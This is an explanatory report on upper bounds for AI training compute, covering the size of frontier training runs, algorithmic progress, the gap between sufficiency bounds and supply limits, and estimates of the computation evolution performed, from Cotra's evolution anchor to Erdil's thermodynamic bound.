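# Upper bounds on AI training compute: how large a training run could get, how much would be enough, and what this says about timing

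## Training compute, and two kinds of upper bound

Training compute is the total number of elementary calculations that go into training one artificial intelligence (AI) model. Forecasters rely on it heavily, partly because more of it has fairly reliably produced better models, and partly because they can count it, whereas nobody has a standard unit for good data or good ideas. Researchers have tried to put two kinds of upper bound on it. Some look for an amount that would surely be enough to train an AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Others look for the largest amount that the world's chips, power stations and money could supply to a single training run. Across both kinds, the figures run from about 10^29 to 10^45 calculations.

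### Measuring a training run

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s means operations per second and measures the speed of a chip, not the size of a training run. Because the numbers are so large, people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A run of 10^29 FLOP is three orders of magnitude, or a thousand times, larger than one of 10^26 FLOP.

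Most of these operations are spent on trial and error. A neural network contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A language model takes in text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The training program compares the prediction with the real token and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction, then repeats this trillions of times. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, describes training as a brute-force alternative to programming. Nobody has to write down how to do the task, but the network needs a huge number of examples, and each one costs money.

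The cost per example is easy to work out for a dense network, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token. To make its guess, the network multiplies each parameter by an incoming value and adds the result to a running sum, which is 2 FLOP per parameter. The training program then works backward from the error. It computes one set of corrections for the parameters and another for the values that flowed between the layers, at about 2 FLOP per parameter each. That makes 6 in all, so

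training compute ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Many recent models are sparse and use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token; for those, N counts only the active ones.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, is a dense model with 405 billion parameters. Training it took 6 × 405 billion, or about 2.4 trillion, FLOP per token. Over some 16 trillion tokens, that comes to roughly 4 × 10^25 FLOP, the figure Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, uses for this run. The hardware provides a rough check. Meta used 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 72 days, and an H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP/s at the precision Meta chose. At top speed, the cluster would have performed about 10^26 FLOP in that time, so the chips did useful work at around 40% of their top speed. Outsiders who know neither N nor D often estimate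 a run's compute this way, from the number of chips, their speed, the training time and an assumed rate of use.

### The frontier at the end of 2026

The frontier run is the training run that uses the most compute at a given date. The largest run with a published estimate trained Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, and used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI, which made the estimate, also finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months. An earlier Epoch AI study found growth of four to five times a year between 2010 and May 2024, so the pace has been roughly steady for over a decade.

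However, Grok 4, which came out in July 2025, was still the largest known run more than a year later, a long time in a series that grows fivefold a year. Secrecy probably explains much of this, since the leading companies no longer publish the size of their runs. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt speculated that Mythos, a model Anthropic previewed in April 2026, used around 10^27 FLOP, based on the company's overall supply of chips. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the Mythos jump, quotes his guess and adds that the longer trend would have put a frontier model at about 10^27 anyway. A calculation in *my picture of the present in ai* gives a similar figure of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for 200,000 H100s running for three months at 40% of their top speed in a low-precision number format.

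A disclosure by Anthropic on December 4, 2026 makes such guesses look less reliable. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of capability, had each used less than 10^26 FLOP, and in many cases far less. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 covered the disclosure in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, notes that the figure includes later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards success.

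"Most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov replied in the same thread that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more. He had guessed 3 × 10^26 for the company's smaller Opus 4 models but now thinks that several of them used less than 10^26, so even a careful outsider's estimate can be off by a factor of three or more. An error of that size matters a good deal for ranking companies but hardly at all for the bounds in the rest of this report, which are two to eighteen orders of magnitude above the frontier. The best-documented figure remains 5 × 10^26, though the real frontier may already be a few times higher.

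### Why a requirement needs a year

The most ambitious use of these numbers is to estimate how much compute would produce transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The best-known attempt is a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. According to Epoch AI's summary of the report, Cotra considered a single trained model that would have this effect when many copies of it ran at once. She stated the compute requirement for the algorithms and network designs of 2020, and the number means very little without that qualification.

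The reason is algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that lets a model reach the same performance with less training compute. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the company, a small AI developer, matched the base model of the Chinese system DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times fewer FLOP. The training run used roughly 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, about half the compute OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020, and cost about half a million dollars. By these figures, the compute required for a model of that quality differs by more than an order of magnitude between Magic's methods and DeepSeek's.

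Effective compute puts such runs on a common scale by multiplying a run's physical compute by the gain from algorithmic progress since a stated base year. Suppose a certain ability is estimated to require 10^30 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and methods have since become 50 times more efficient. A run of 5 × 10^26 physical FLOP then amounts to 2.5 × 10^28 FLOP of effective compute in 2020 terms. The remaining gap is a factor of 40, whereas comparing the raw numbers would give 2,000. Dividing the requirement by 50 instead gives the same result, but doing both counts the same progress twice.

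The multiplier depends on what counts as "the same performance". Magic measured how well each model predicts text that it has never seen. Against DeepSeek V4 Pro, its saving was 48-fold on computer code, 45-fold on research papers and 127-fold on mathematical reasoning. Against another open model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, the saving on mathematics was only 15-fold. A multiplier based on prediction error alone would also miss some gains in capability. Figures that 机器之心 reports from Anthropic's post show OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o1 with nearly identical prediction error, at 0.904, but scores of 127 and 142.5 on a broad index of capability. Reinforcement learning made most of that difference.

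Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, concludes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains so thoroughly that a model's prediction error is now a much better guide to its ability than the size of its training run. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in one run. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since developers need vast amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. The FLOP count of the final run leaves out the experiments that found the efficient training recipe, which limits training compute as a measure and affects every estimate based on it.

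### Enough, and available

Cotra divided her forecast into two questions: how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms, and what year somebody could afford that much. Each question has its own kind of upper bound.

A sufficiency bound is an amount of compute that someone judges to be enough for transformative AI. The true requirement is at or below it, possibly far below. The classic example is Cotra's evolution anchor of about 10^41 FLOP, an estimate of the computation that all animal nervous systems have performed over evolutionary history. The reasoning is that this much computation once produced human intelligence. Each sufficiency bound assumes the algorithms of a particular year, and it falls as methods improve.

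A supply limit is the most compute that one training run could get, either by a given date or ever. It depends on industrial growth and hardly at all on algorithms, and it usually rises as companies build more chips and power stations. Epoch AI estimates that runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP will likely be feasible by 2030. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, half the growth rate of frontier runs. Runs can outpace the supply of new chips for a while by taking a larger share of them or by lasting longer. Longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI, and if runs stop getting longer, growth could slow after 2027.

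A car journey shows why an amount that would be enough should not be treated as the amount needed. A driver about to cross unfamiliar country asks how much fuel to take, and a cautious friend says 100 litres will certainly be enough. The only filling station has 40 litres left. The driver would be wrong to give up the trip for that reason, because it might take only 15 litres. The trip is impossible only if it takes more than 40 litres, and the friend's estimate doesn't show that it does.

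The evolution anchor exceeds Epoch AI's estimate for 2030 by almost twelve orders of magnitude, but inferring from this that transformative AI must be far off would be the same mistake. That conclusion needs a lower bound on the requirement, a figure below which training surely fails, and the bound would have to exceed the supply limit. One of Cotra's own alternatives to the evolution anchor, which starts from the computation a single human brain performs while growing up, has a median of about 10^28 FLOP. That is comfortably within the 2030 estimate, though she gave this alternative a weight of only 5%.

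People also make the opposite mistake of treating a supply limit as a forecast. Even if a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is feasible in 2030, it might not produce transformative AI, and it might never be funded. The two bounds support a positive conclusion only when supply reaches the sufficiency bound, with both expressed in terms of the same year's algorithms. From then on, if the sufficiency bound is sound, a lack of compute can't be what prevents transformative AI, though other obstacles may remain. Karnofsky mentions the difficulty of setting up training so that a model gets enough tries at the tasks that matter, such as doing original science.

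Almost all of these bounds are soft. They rest on plausible premises rather than proof, so the true value may exceed them, and a careful forecaster states how likely that is. Cotra gave a 10% probability that all her biological comparisons, including the one with evolution, seriously underestimate the compute required. Karnofsky, by contrast, considers the evolution figure very conservative because machine learning can progress much faster than natural selection. Supply limits are also soft. Epoch AI's figure for 2030 depends on assumptions about power, chips and data, and Epoch notes that a developer willing to pay for new power stations and plan three to five years ahead could exceed it.

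The table places the main figures on one scale, with today's frontier taken as 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with today's frontier | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 500 times smaller | Roughly the scale of PaLM, Google's 2022 language model, at 2.5 × 10^24 |
| 5 × 10^26 | 1 | Grok 4, the largest run with a published estimate |
| 10^29 | 200 times larger | About what one run could get by 2030 (supply limit) |
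| 10^36 | 2 billion times larger | A run that some forecasters judge very likely to be enough with algorithms of about 2020 (sufficiency bound) |
| 10^41 | 2 × 10^14 times larger | The evolution anchor: the computation of all animal nervous systems over evolutionary history (sufficiency bound) |
| 10^45 | 2 × 10^18 times larger | The high end of estimates of the computation done by evolution (sufficiency bound) |

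## Counting the computation done by evolution

The evolution anchor assumes that researchers can search for intelligent systems at least as efficiently as natural selection, which had no foresight and simply preserved the variants that reproduced. If so, the amount of computation evolution used should be enough for researchers too, but that amount is hard to estimate.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined the argument in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), paying particular attention to a selection effect: anyone who asks the question lives on a planet where evolution produced intelligence. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) used the argument to set her highest estimate of the compute required. Her version makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that researchers' network designs and training methods save very little computation compared with simulating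 natural selection, starting from a randomly connected network of a few dozen neurons.

There are good reasons to think researchers could search more efficiently than evolution did. Cotra points out that the size of an animal population depends on how many animals a habitat can support, not on how many an efficient search would need. Natural selection is also a noisy test, since an animal with a slightly better brain may still die in a drought. Researchers can test directly for the ability they want.

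The argument also needs some less obvious assumptions, which Ahuja and Schmidt list in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a review from a 2023 mentorship programme. One is that human-level intelligence is roughly enough for a transformative effect. Another is that the activity of nervous systems is a fair measure of the computation evolution did. A third is that it makes sense to express that activity in FLOP, and this assumption causes most of the trouble with the numbers.

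### Counting nervous systems

Cotra multiplied the time since the first neurons by the computation that all nervous systems together perform per second. As the start date, she used the point when animals split off from the other branches of complex life, about 600 million years ago. That is 1.9 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounded to 10^16.

For the rate, she needed a typical animal. Creatures with large brains come to mind first, but tiny ones are so numerous that they matter about as much. Between 10^20 and 10^22 nematodes, a group of small worms, are alive today. One well-studied species, *C. elegans*, has about 7,500 synapses, the junctions through which nerve cells pass signals, and she assumed that each worm performs about 10^4 FLOP/s. Together, 10^21 worms would perform 10^25 FLOP/s. Seven billion humans at 10^15 FLOP/s each come to 7 × 10^24, slightly less than the worms. Humans have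 been this numerous for only a moment of evolutionary history, however, whereas the number of tiny animals has probably stayed about the same. She therefore treated the average ancestor as something like a nematode:

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s per animal = 10^41 FLOP.

An estimate that starts from animal carbon gives some support to the rate of 10^25. In *Computational capacity of life in relation to the universe*, Kurian (2025) began with the carbon in all living animals, about 2 billion tonnes. He assumed that brains contain 1% of it and that each neuron contains a billionth of a gram of carbon, which gives 2 × 10^22 neurons. At 1,000 operations a second each, they would perform about 10^25 operations a second.

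Cotra's and Kurian's estimates agree partly by luck, because hers assumes more neurons but fewer FLOP/s per neuron, and the two differences happen to cancel. *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so 10^21 worms have about 3 × 10^23 neurons, and Cotra estimates that each neuron performs only about 33 FLOP/s.

### How far the factors could move

The length of time is the least uncertain part of the calculation, since using a full billion years would only triple the total. The number of animals could be ten times higher or lower because of uncertainty about nematodes alone, and the range for nematodes comes from present-day populations, which may not resemble those of 500 million years ago.

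The computation per animal is much harder to estimate, because nobody knows how many FLOP it takes to reproduce what a nerve cell does. For the human brain, Cotra relied on Joe Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). According to Carlsmith, the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each passes a signal about 0.1 to 2 times a second, for a total of 10^13 to 2 × 10^15 signals a second. Cotra's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s therefore corresponds to about 0.5 to 100 FLOP per signal.

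If a worm's 7,500 synapses are about as busy as human ones, they pass between 750 and 15,000 signals a second. At roughly one FLOP per signal, 10^4 FLOP/s is a reasonable guess for the worm's nervous system.

However, published estimates for the human brain differ far more than this. Ahuja and Schmidt report that those in Carlsmith's survey run from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. If the figure for the worm changed in proportion to the figure for the brain, the evolution anchor could be as low as 10^38 FLOP or as high as almost 10^48. Uncertainty about one question in neuroscience, how much computation the brain does, would then produce a far larger range than the other two factors together.

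### The spread, and the chance that more is needed

Cotra treated 10^41 FLOP as an uncertain estimate. She combined her uncertainty about each factor with her uncertainty about how well current network designs compare with brains, then widened the result with a lopsided bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The curve has a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude, so if it were symmetrical, about two-thirds of it would lie between 10^36 and 10^46 FLOP. She gave it a longer tail on the low side because she thought considerably less computation than evolution performed could be enough.

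She also considered lowering the centre of the distribution, since she could see fairly simple ways to improve on evolution. She left it at 10^41 as an "easy fudge", because her count might be too low in other respects. She had left out the forerunners of true neurons, and for animals with very few neurons, simulating the DNA might take more computation than simulating the nervous system. She had also spent less time on the evolution anchor than on any of her other comparisons, so the figure deserves less weight than its frequent use suggests.

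Cotra gave a 10% probability to all the biological comparisons falling short. She thought 25% was defensible, but she didn't see how anyone could justify 50% or more. She argued partly that machine learning had already achieved a lot with very little computation. AlphaStar, a program DeepMind trained in 2019 to play the strategy game StarCraft II, used about 10^23 FLOP. By her count, evolution performed more than that every second. If a FLOP of machine learning accomplished no more than a FLOP of evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably tiny and jellyfish-like.

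The comparison has become more lopsided since then. At 10^25 FLOP/s, evolution would do the 5 × 10^26 FLOP of Grok 4's training run in 50 seconds. Ahuja and Schmidt make the same point with GPT-4, whose training run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP comes to two seconds, and say they find it hard to take such enormous bounds seriously. Language models learn from text that evolved brains wrote, an advantage that evolution lacked. Even so, it would be strange if training were less efficient than natural selection and still got this far on less than a minute's worth of evolution's computation.

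Her other argument is that experts' doubts are weak evidence against a run of 10^41 FLOP succeeding. A run of that size was almost twenty orders of magnitude beyond what anyone could reasonably afford in 2020, and even specialists who doubt that machine learning can lead to transformative AI have rarely considered what it would do. This seems right, but it only removes a reason for pessimism and provides no evidence that such a run would succeed.

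Cotra's 10% is the chance that the requirement lies beyond anything the evolution anchor predicts, including the upper part of its distribution around 10^41 FLOP. The chance that the requirement exceeds 10^41 FLOP is higher. She separately gave a 10% probability to the evolution anchor being the right guide, and in that case the requirement is as likely to be above 10^41 as below it, which adds another 5%. On her numbers, then, the chance that 10^41 FLOP would not be enough is at least 15%, and slightly higher once her other comparisons, which also have upper tails, are included. Marius Hobbhahn, a critic cited by Ahuja and Schmidt, would cut the evolution anchor's weight to 3% because evolutionary algorithms are so inefficient. That change alone would lower the figure back toward 10%.

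### Counting energy instead of animals

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, proposed a way to bound evolution's computation. As Ahuja and Schmidt describe it, he starts from the energy available on Earth and calculates how much computation it could power. This method doesn't require counting animals or deciding what a synapse does.

The Landauer limit, the least energy needed to erase one bit, links energy use to computation. To erase a bit, a device has to bring two possible states, 0 and 1, to the same final state. This reduces the disorder in the device, so by the second law of thermodynamics it must release enough heat to increase the disorder of its surroundings by at least as much. The minimum energy is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. At 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of empty space, this is about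 3 × 10^-23 joules.

Erdil put the Earth's energy budget at 4 × 10^24 joules a year, about as much as the planet absorbs from sunlight. This part of the calculation is solid. Lloyd and Reilly (2025), in *Natural Intelligence*, give 1.7 × 10^17 watts for the sunlight that reaches the Earth, or 5.4 × 10^24 joules a year. About 30% of it reflects back into space, which leaves about 3.8 × 10^24 joules.

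Dividing the yearly budget by the cost of one erasure gives about 10^47 erasures a year. Nothing on Earth comes close to that, so Erdil made four deductions:

| Reason for the deduction | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Each FLOP probably took evolution 100 to 1,000 bit erasures | 2 to 3 |
| Real physical systems use far more energy than the Landauer limit | 4 to 5 |
| Most of the Earth's energy plays no part in evolution | 2 to 3 |
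| The Earth's surface is at about 300 K, not 3 K | 2 |
| **All four together** | **10 to 13** |

He took off 11 orders of magnitude in all. That leaves 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 FLOP over a billion years. The 10^36 here is a yearly rate for the whole planet and is unrelated to the sufficiency bound of 10^36 FLOP for a single training run.

The total over a billion years would be 10^46 FLOP if every deduction were at its smallest, and 10^43 if every deduction were at its largest. Erdil's 10^45 is toward the high end of his range, which is appropriate for a figure he meant as a safe upper bound.

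Erdil's deduction of two to three orders of magnitude for unused energy is well supported. According to Lloyd and Reilly, photosynthesis captures 10^14 to 10^15 watts as chemical energy, which is roughly 0.1% to 1% of the energy budget.

The deduction for inefficiency is more doubtful, because biological processes differ so much in efficiency. *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells* (Kempes, Wolpert and colleagues, 2017) compares the energy cells use with the theoretical minimum for the same task. When a cell builds a protein, it picks amino acids out of a mixture of 20 kinds and joins them in a prescribed order. The minimum energy for this is about 1.2 × 10^-20 joules per amino acid, and the cell uses 3.2 × 10^-19, only 26 times as much. Copying DNA takes 165 times the minimum, and the paper cites estimates that synapses use 10^5 to 10^8 times the Landauer limit.

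Erdil's deduction of four to five orders of magnitude thus falls between the figures for the chemistry of the cell and those for the activity of the nervous system. The synapse figures are the relevant ones for estimating how much computation brains did. Deducting five to eight orders of magnitude instead gives a total of 10^40 to 10^45 FLOP, a range that includes Cotra's 10^41.

The Landauer limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer that never erased anything could in theory avoid it. This hardly matters for animals, because synapses use at least 100,000 times as much energy as the limit.

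### Using the brain's own efficiency

Ahuja and Schmidt tried to tighten Erdil's bound by using the energy efficiency of human beings, instead of starting from the Landauer limit and guessing how far short of it real systems fall. A brain uses about 20 watts. If it performs 10^15 FLOP/s, each FLOP takes 2 × 10^-14 joules. Dividing the whole body's 100 watts by the same number of operations gives 10^-13 joules per FLOP. The average joule of sunlight surely produces less computation than a joule in a human brain, since most sunlight only warms air, land and water. Applying the human rate to all the energy the Earth receives should therefore give an upper bound.

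Their highest values are 6 × 10^40 FLOP using the brain's efficiency and 2 × 10^40 FLOP using the body's. They therefore suggest that someone who accepts the approach could lower the evolution anchor from 10^41 FLOP to about 2 × 10^40 FLOP.

These values seem to cover only one year of sunlight. At 2 × 10^-14 joules per FLOP, a year's energy is enough for 2 × 10^38 FLOP, and a billion years' energy is enough for 2 × 10^47. A total of only 6 × 10^40 over a billion years would imply that a 20-watt brain performs 3 × 10^8 FLOP/s, thousands of times below the lowest estimate in Carlsmith's survey. If the energy is from a single year, the implied speed is 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which is a sensible high estimate. The accompanying spreadsheet, *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, divides the "energy in the system" by the energy used per FLOP, so the mistake is probably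 in the energy figure. When Ahuja and Schmidt posted their summary, they warned that it was a draft and might not be fully fact-checked.

The recalculation is therefore no reason to lower the anchor. Over a billion years, the same method gives a looser bound than Erdil's because it doesn't deduct the sunlight that living things never captured. Taking off two to three orders of magnitude for that gives between 2 × 10^44 and 2 × 10^45 FLOP, which is almost exactly Erdil's result and a useful check on his work. His deductions imply that a FLOP uses between 3 × 10^-15 and 3 × 10^-13 joules, and the brain's 2 × 10^-14 is near the middle of that range.

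The brain's efficiency also helps explain why the energy count exceeds the animal count by four orders of magnitude. At 2 × 10^-14 joules per FLOP, the 10^25 FLOP/s of all nervous systems would take about 2 × 10^11 watts, which is between 1/5,000 and 1/500 of the energy that photosynthesis captures. Living things use the rest to grow, move, reproduce and repair themselves, and most of them have no neurons. Erdil counts all of this energy as if it powered brains. The longer period he used accounts for another factor of three. The totals of 10^41 and 10^45 are compatible because Cotra estimated how much computation nervous systems did, while Erdil calculated a ceiling that they could hardly have exceeded.

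### What counts as an operation

Physicists have calculated the computing capacity of life for other purposes, and some of their totals are vastly higher. In *The free energy requirements of biological organisms; implications for evolution*, Wolpert (2018) generalized Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit to any computation that turns an input into an output. The minimum depends on how much the computation reduces disorder, so precise behaviour takes more energy than noisy behaviour. He concluded that the supply of sunlight limits how fast the biosphere can compute, but he didn't calculate the limit.

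Estimating evolution's computation requires choosing a unit. *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (2023) sets out the general approach, in which the maximum rate of any biological operation depends on the available power, the share of it that the process can use, and the energy each operation needs. The less energy an operation needs, the higher the limit. *Life's Energy and Information* reports an estimate by the physicist Victor Gorshkov that life could process 10^35 bits a second with the energy from photosynthesis, assuming that each bit takes about 10^-21 joules, close to the theoretical minimum. If each operation instead took as much energy as a FLOP does in the brain, the same energy would support less than 10^29 FLOP/s.

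Some estimates ignore energy, so they can give impossible results. *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere* gives a potential rate of 10^39 operations a second, assuming that cells read all the DNA on Earth at once, at 30 letters a second. Based on figures from Kempes and colleagues, a cell uses about 10^-18 joules to copy one letter of DNA. At that rate, 10^39 operations a second would require thousands of times as much power as the Earth absorbs from the sun. Even at the theoretical minimum for copying a letter, about 6 × 10^-21 joules, they would require 45 times as much. The estimate reflects the amount of DNA on Earth and is a poor measure of how much computation life does.

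Kempes and colleagues counted an operation that cells definitely perform, joining amino acids into proteins. Their deliberately low estimate, based on the slowest-growing bacteria, is about 2 × 10^30 of these steps a second for the biosphere. That rate would give roughly 2 × 10^47 steps over four billion years.

Lloyd and Reilly counted far more kinds of events. Their unit, the "bio-op", is an elementary molecular change with a biological function, such as making or breaking a chemical bond. Bond energies range from a few hundredths of an electronvolt to about three electronvolts (one electronvolt is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules). They divided the power captured by photosynthesis by energies of this size and got 10^33 to 10^35 bio-ops a second, and 10^50 to 10^52 over the history of life.

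They wrote their paper after trying to reproduce Kurian's results and getting very different ones. Kurian gives 10^25 operations a second as the conventional estimate for neurons, but he says this is a drastic underestimate. He proposes that life also computes with light. Certain protein fibres inside cells contain networks of molecules that can share a single ultraviolet photon and release it faster than one molecule could alone, an effect called superradiance. He estimates that each fibre can perform up to 10^13 operations a second. Assuming 100 fibres in every cell of every organism with complex cells, including plants, animals and fungi, he gets more than 10^41 operations a second, and an upper limit of 10^60 operations over the history of the Earth.

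Kurian's limit is much too high to be a realistic estimate of how much computation life has done. He based it on how fast the fibres could change state rather than how often they do. The experiments behind it measured how the fibres give off light. They show that the effect exists at room temperature, but not that cells use it to compute. If every operation used one photon of the kind that excites the fibres, 10^41 operations a second would also require about 400,000 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

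The main results are as follows:

| Kind of operation | Operations per second | Total over the period counted |
|---|---|---|
| Activity of animal nervous systems, in FLOP | 10^25 | 10^41 |
| FLOP that the energy captured by life could pay for | 3 × 10^28 | 10^45 |
| Joining amino acids into proteins | 2 × 10^30 | 2 × 10^47 |
| Making and breaking chemical bonds | 10^33 to 10^35 | 10^50 to 10^52 |
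| Light-driven changes in protein fibres (speed limit) | 10^41 | 10^60 |

These totals differ by 19 orders of magnitude, mostly because they count different things. Estimates for a single human brain vary for the same reason. Lloyd and Reilly give about 10^19 operations a second if every binding of a signalling molecule at a synapse counts as one operation, 10^15 to 10^18 if only the firing of neurons and synapses counts, and a few times 10^12 if only the information in the neurons' signals counts.

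For this reason, comparing 10^51 chemical operations with a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP doesn't show that training runs would have to grow by 24 orders of magnitude to match evolution. A FLOP count leaves out the enormous number of physical changes a chip makes for each FLOP, and a fair comparison would have to either exclude such changes on both sides or include them on both. The two totals in FLOP, 10^41 and 10^45, are at least attempts at a fair comparison.

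The estimate also depends on which of evolution's activities a search for intelligence would have to repeat. Most of life's chemistry keeps cells alive, which a search run on a computer wouldn't need to reproduce. Evolution's search consisted of changes in DNA and the survival of some animals over others, and brain activity is only a stand-in for the computation that search required. Wolpert suggests a more direct approach, in which his method can treat one generation of a population as the input and the next generation, after selection, as the output. This would give the least energy needed to run natural selection itself, but he doesn't calculate it for any real population.

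## What the evolutionary counts leave out

Cotra's 10^41 FLOP and Erdil's 10^45 are both estimates of the computation living things did on Earth. Repeating evolution on a computer could take more, because the program would also have to simulate the animals' environment, and because intelligence may have evolved on Earth partly by luck. It could take far less, because natural selection is an inefficient way to search for intelligence. The proposed corrections range from less than one part in a trillion to twenty orders of magnitude or more.

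### Simulating the surroundings

An animal's nerve cells respond to its surroundings, so a program that simulates them must simulate the surroundings too. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, compared this with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which needs a board as well as a player. He thought that leaving out this computation could make the estimate too low by many orders of magnitude, but he couldn't say how many, since nobody knows how detailed a world must be before intelligence can evolve in it. For scale, he noted that the video game Minecraft needs a computer capable of about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, and that a supercomputer for weather forecasting reaches 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

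Ahuja and Schmidt calculated totals for such examples by assuming that the hardware runs for all 10^16 seconds of animal evolution. The total for Minecraft is 5 × 10^27 FLOP. For the weather, they used an older machine, the Earth Simulator, and got 4 × 10^29 FLOP, or more if the simulation extends beyond the atmosphere. Even with Sempere's newer supercomputer, the total would be only 6 × 10^32 FLOP. Adding that to 10^41 FLOP would increase it by less than one part in a hundred million.

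These additions are tiny because each one pays for a single world that all the animals share. A fuller formula is

total = 10^16 seconds × [10^21 animals × (10^4 + e) + W],

where e is the FLOP/s spent on each animal's own body and surroundings, and W is the FLOP/s spent on the shared world. W makes a difference only when it approaches 10^25. Spread over the Earth's surface, that is 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per square metre, or one Minecraft computer for every 25 square metres of land and sea. Such a world could be quite detailed, and it would still only double the anchor.

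The total is far more sensitive to e. The count allows 10^4 FLOP/s for a worm's nervous system, so simulating the surroundings would dominate the total if it took more than this per animal. If every worm had its own computer running Minecraft, the total would be 5 × 10^48 FLOP, almost eight orders of magnitude above the anchor. Most of that computation would be wasted, since a worm with 302 neurons can't notice most of what the game computes. Cotra observed elsewhere in her report that video games and the programs that play them use roughly similar amounts of computation. If the same were true of animals and their surroundings, the anchor would roughly double, which is trivial next to her spread of five orders of magnitude.

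Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to work out the simplest world that would be enough, and gave up. A smaller world holds fewer animals, and once a forecaster chooses both the size of the world and the number of animals, the estimate no longer rests on what evolution did. They also considered limiting the detail to what animals can perceive, but this would leave out microbes and other unseen organisms that shaped human evolution.

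Shulman and Bostrom expect simulating the environment to take a manageable amount of compute. A good test of an animal's abilities might take far fewer operations than simulating its brain for a lifetime, and an artificial environment could reward abstract reasoning directly instead of traits such as fast reflexes. This is plausible, though nobody has shown that intelligence would evolve in such an environment.

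### Atoms and energy

A blogger who writes as Meandering Moose took the demand for realism to its limit. Natural selection changes DNA, so on this view there is no reason to count brains and ignore the rest of the body and the environment, and a true upper bound has to simulate molecules. As Ahuja and Schmidt report, the calculation starts with 10^10 people of 10^28 atoms each, multiplies by a million to cover other life and the environment, and allows one FLOP per atom per second:

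10^10 × 10^28 × 10^6 × 10^16 seconds = 10^60 FLOP.

The original post gives 10^70, which is probably a typing error. The factor of a million is a guess that brings the total to 10^44 atoms, about as many as in a thousandth of the ocean. One FLOP per atom per second is certainly too low, since atoms interact and molecular simulations usually advance in steps of about 10^-15 seconds. One FLOP per atom per step would give 10^75.

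Neither number is a likely requirement. Shulman and Bostrom note that nature didn't have to simulate a physically realistic world, and they agree that doing so with complete microscopic accuracy would be infeasible on a computer. But they doubt that the best environment for evolving intelligence is the one that copies nature most closely. The atom count would matter only if intelligence depended on chemical detail that no simpler program could imitate.

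Simulating a process on a computer can take far more operations than the energy behind the process could power, so Erdil's energy budget doesn't rule out totals like 10^60, even though evolution ran on a fixed supply of sunlight. When a cell copies one letter of DNA, for example, it uses so little energy that Erdil's budget allows less than a thousandth of a FLOP for it, but a program that followed the atoms involved would need a great many FLOPs. His 10^45 is therefore a ceiling on the computation that brains did, and Ahuja and Schmidt caution that it probably leaves out the computation needed to simulate the environment.

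In practice, a search modelled on evolution wouldn't simulate the chemistry of copying. A genetic algorithm, a program that breeds candidate solutions and keeps the best, copies a string of symbols in memory instead. Whether the energy budget is a safe upper bound depends on how many such shortcuts are available.

### Where to search

More computation doesn't help a search if the space being searched contains no solution. Evolution searched the space of bodies that DNA can build, which includes bodies with human brains. Jennifer Lin argues in a 2022 review of the bio anchors report that nobody knows how to specify a space of programs that contains general intelligence and is practical to search.

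Lin objects that the counts leave out three things a rerun of evolution would need: a complex environment, bodies with senses and limbs to connect the brains to it, and a range of possible brain designs. She says simulating the environment and bodies could take a significant share of the computation, though she doesn't say how much. She doesn't consider them a technological obstacle, given the state of virtual reality. She is more worried about the range of designs. Brains combine signals that run forward and backward in complicated ways, and their structure changes over a lifetime, whereas a typical artificial network keeps the same layout throughout training.

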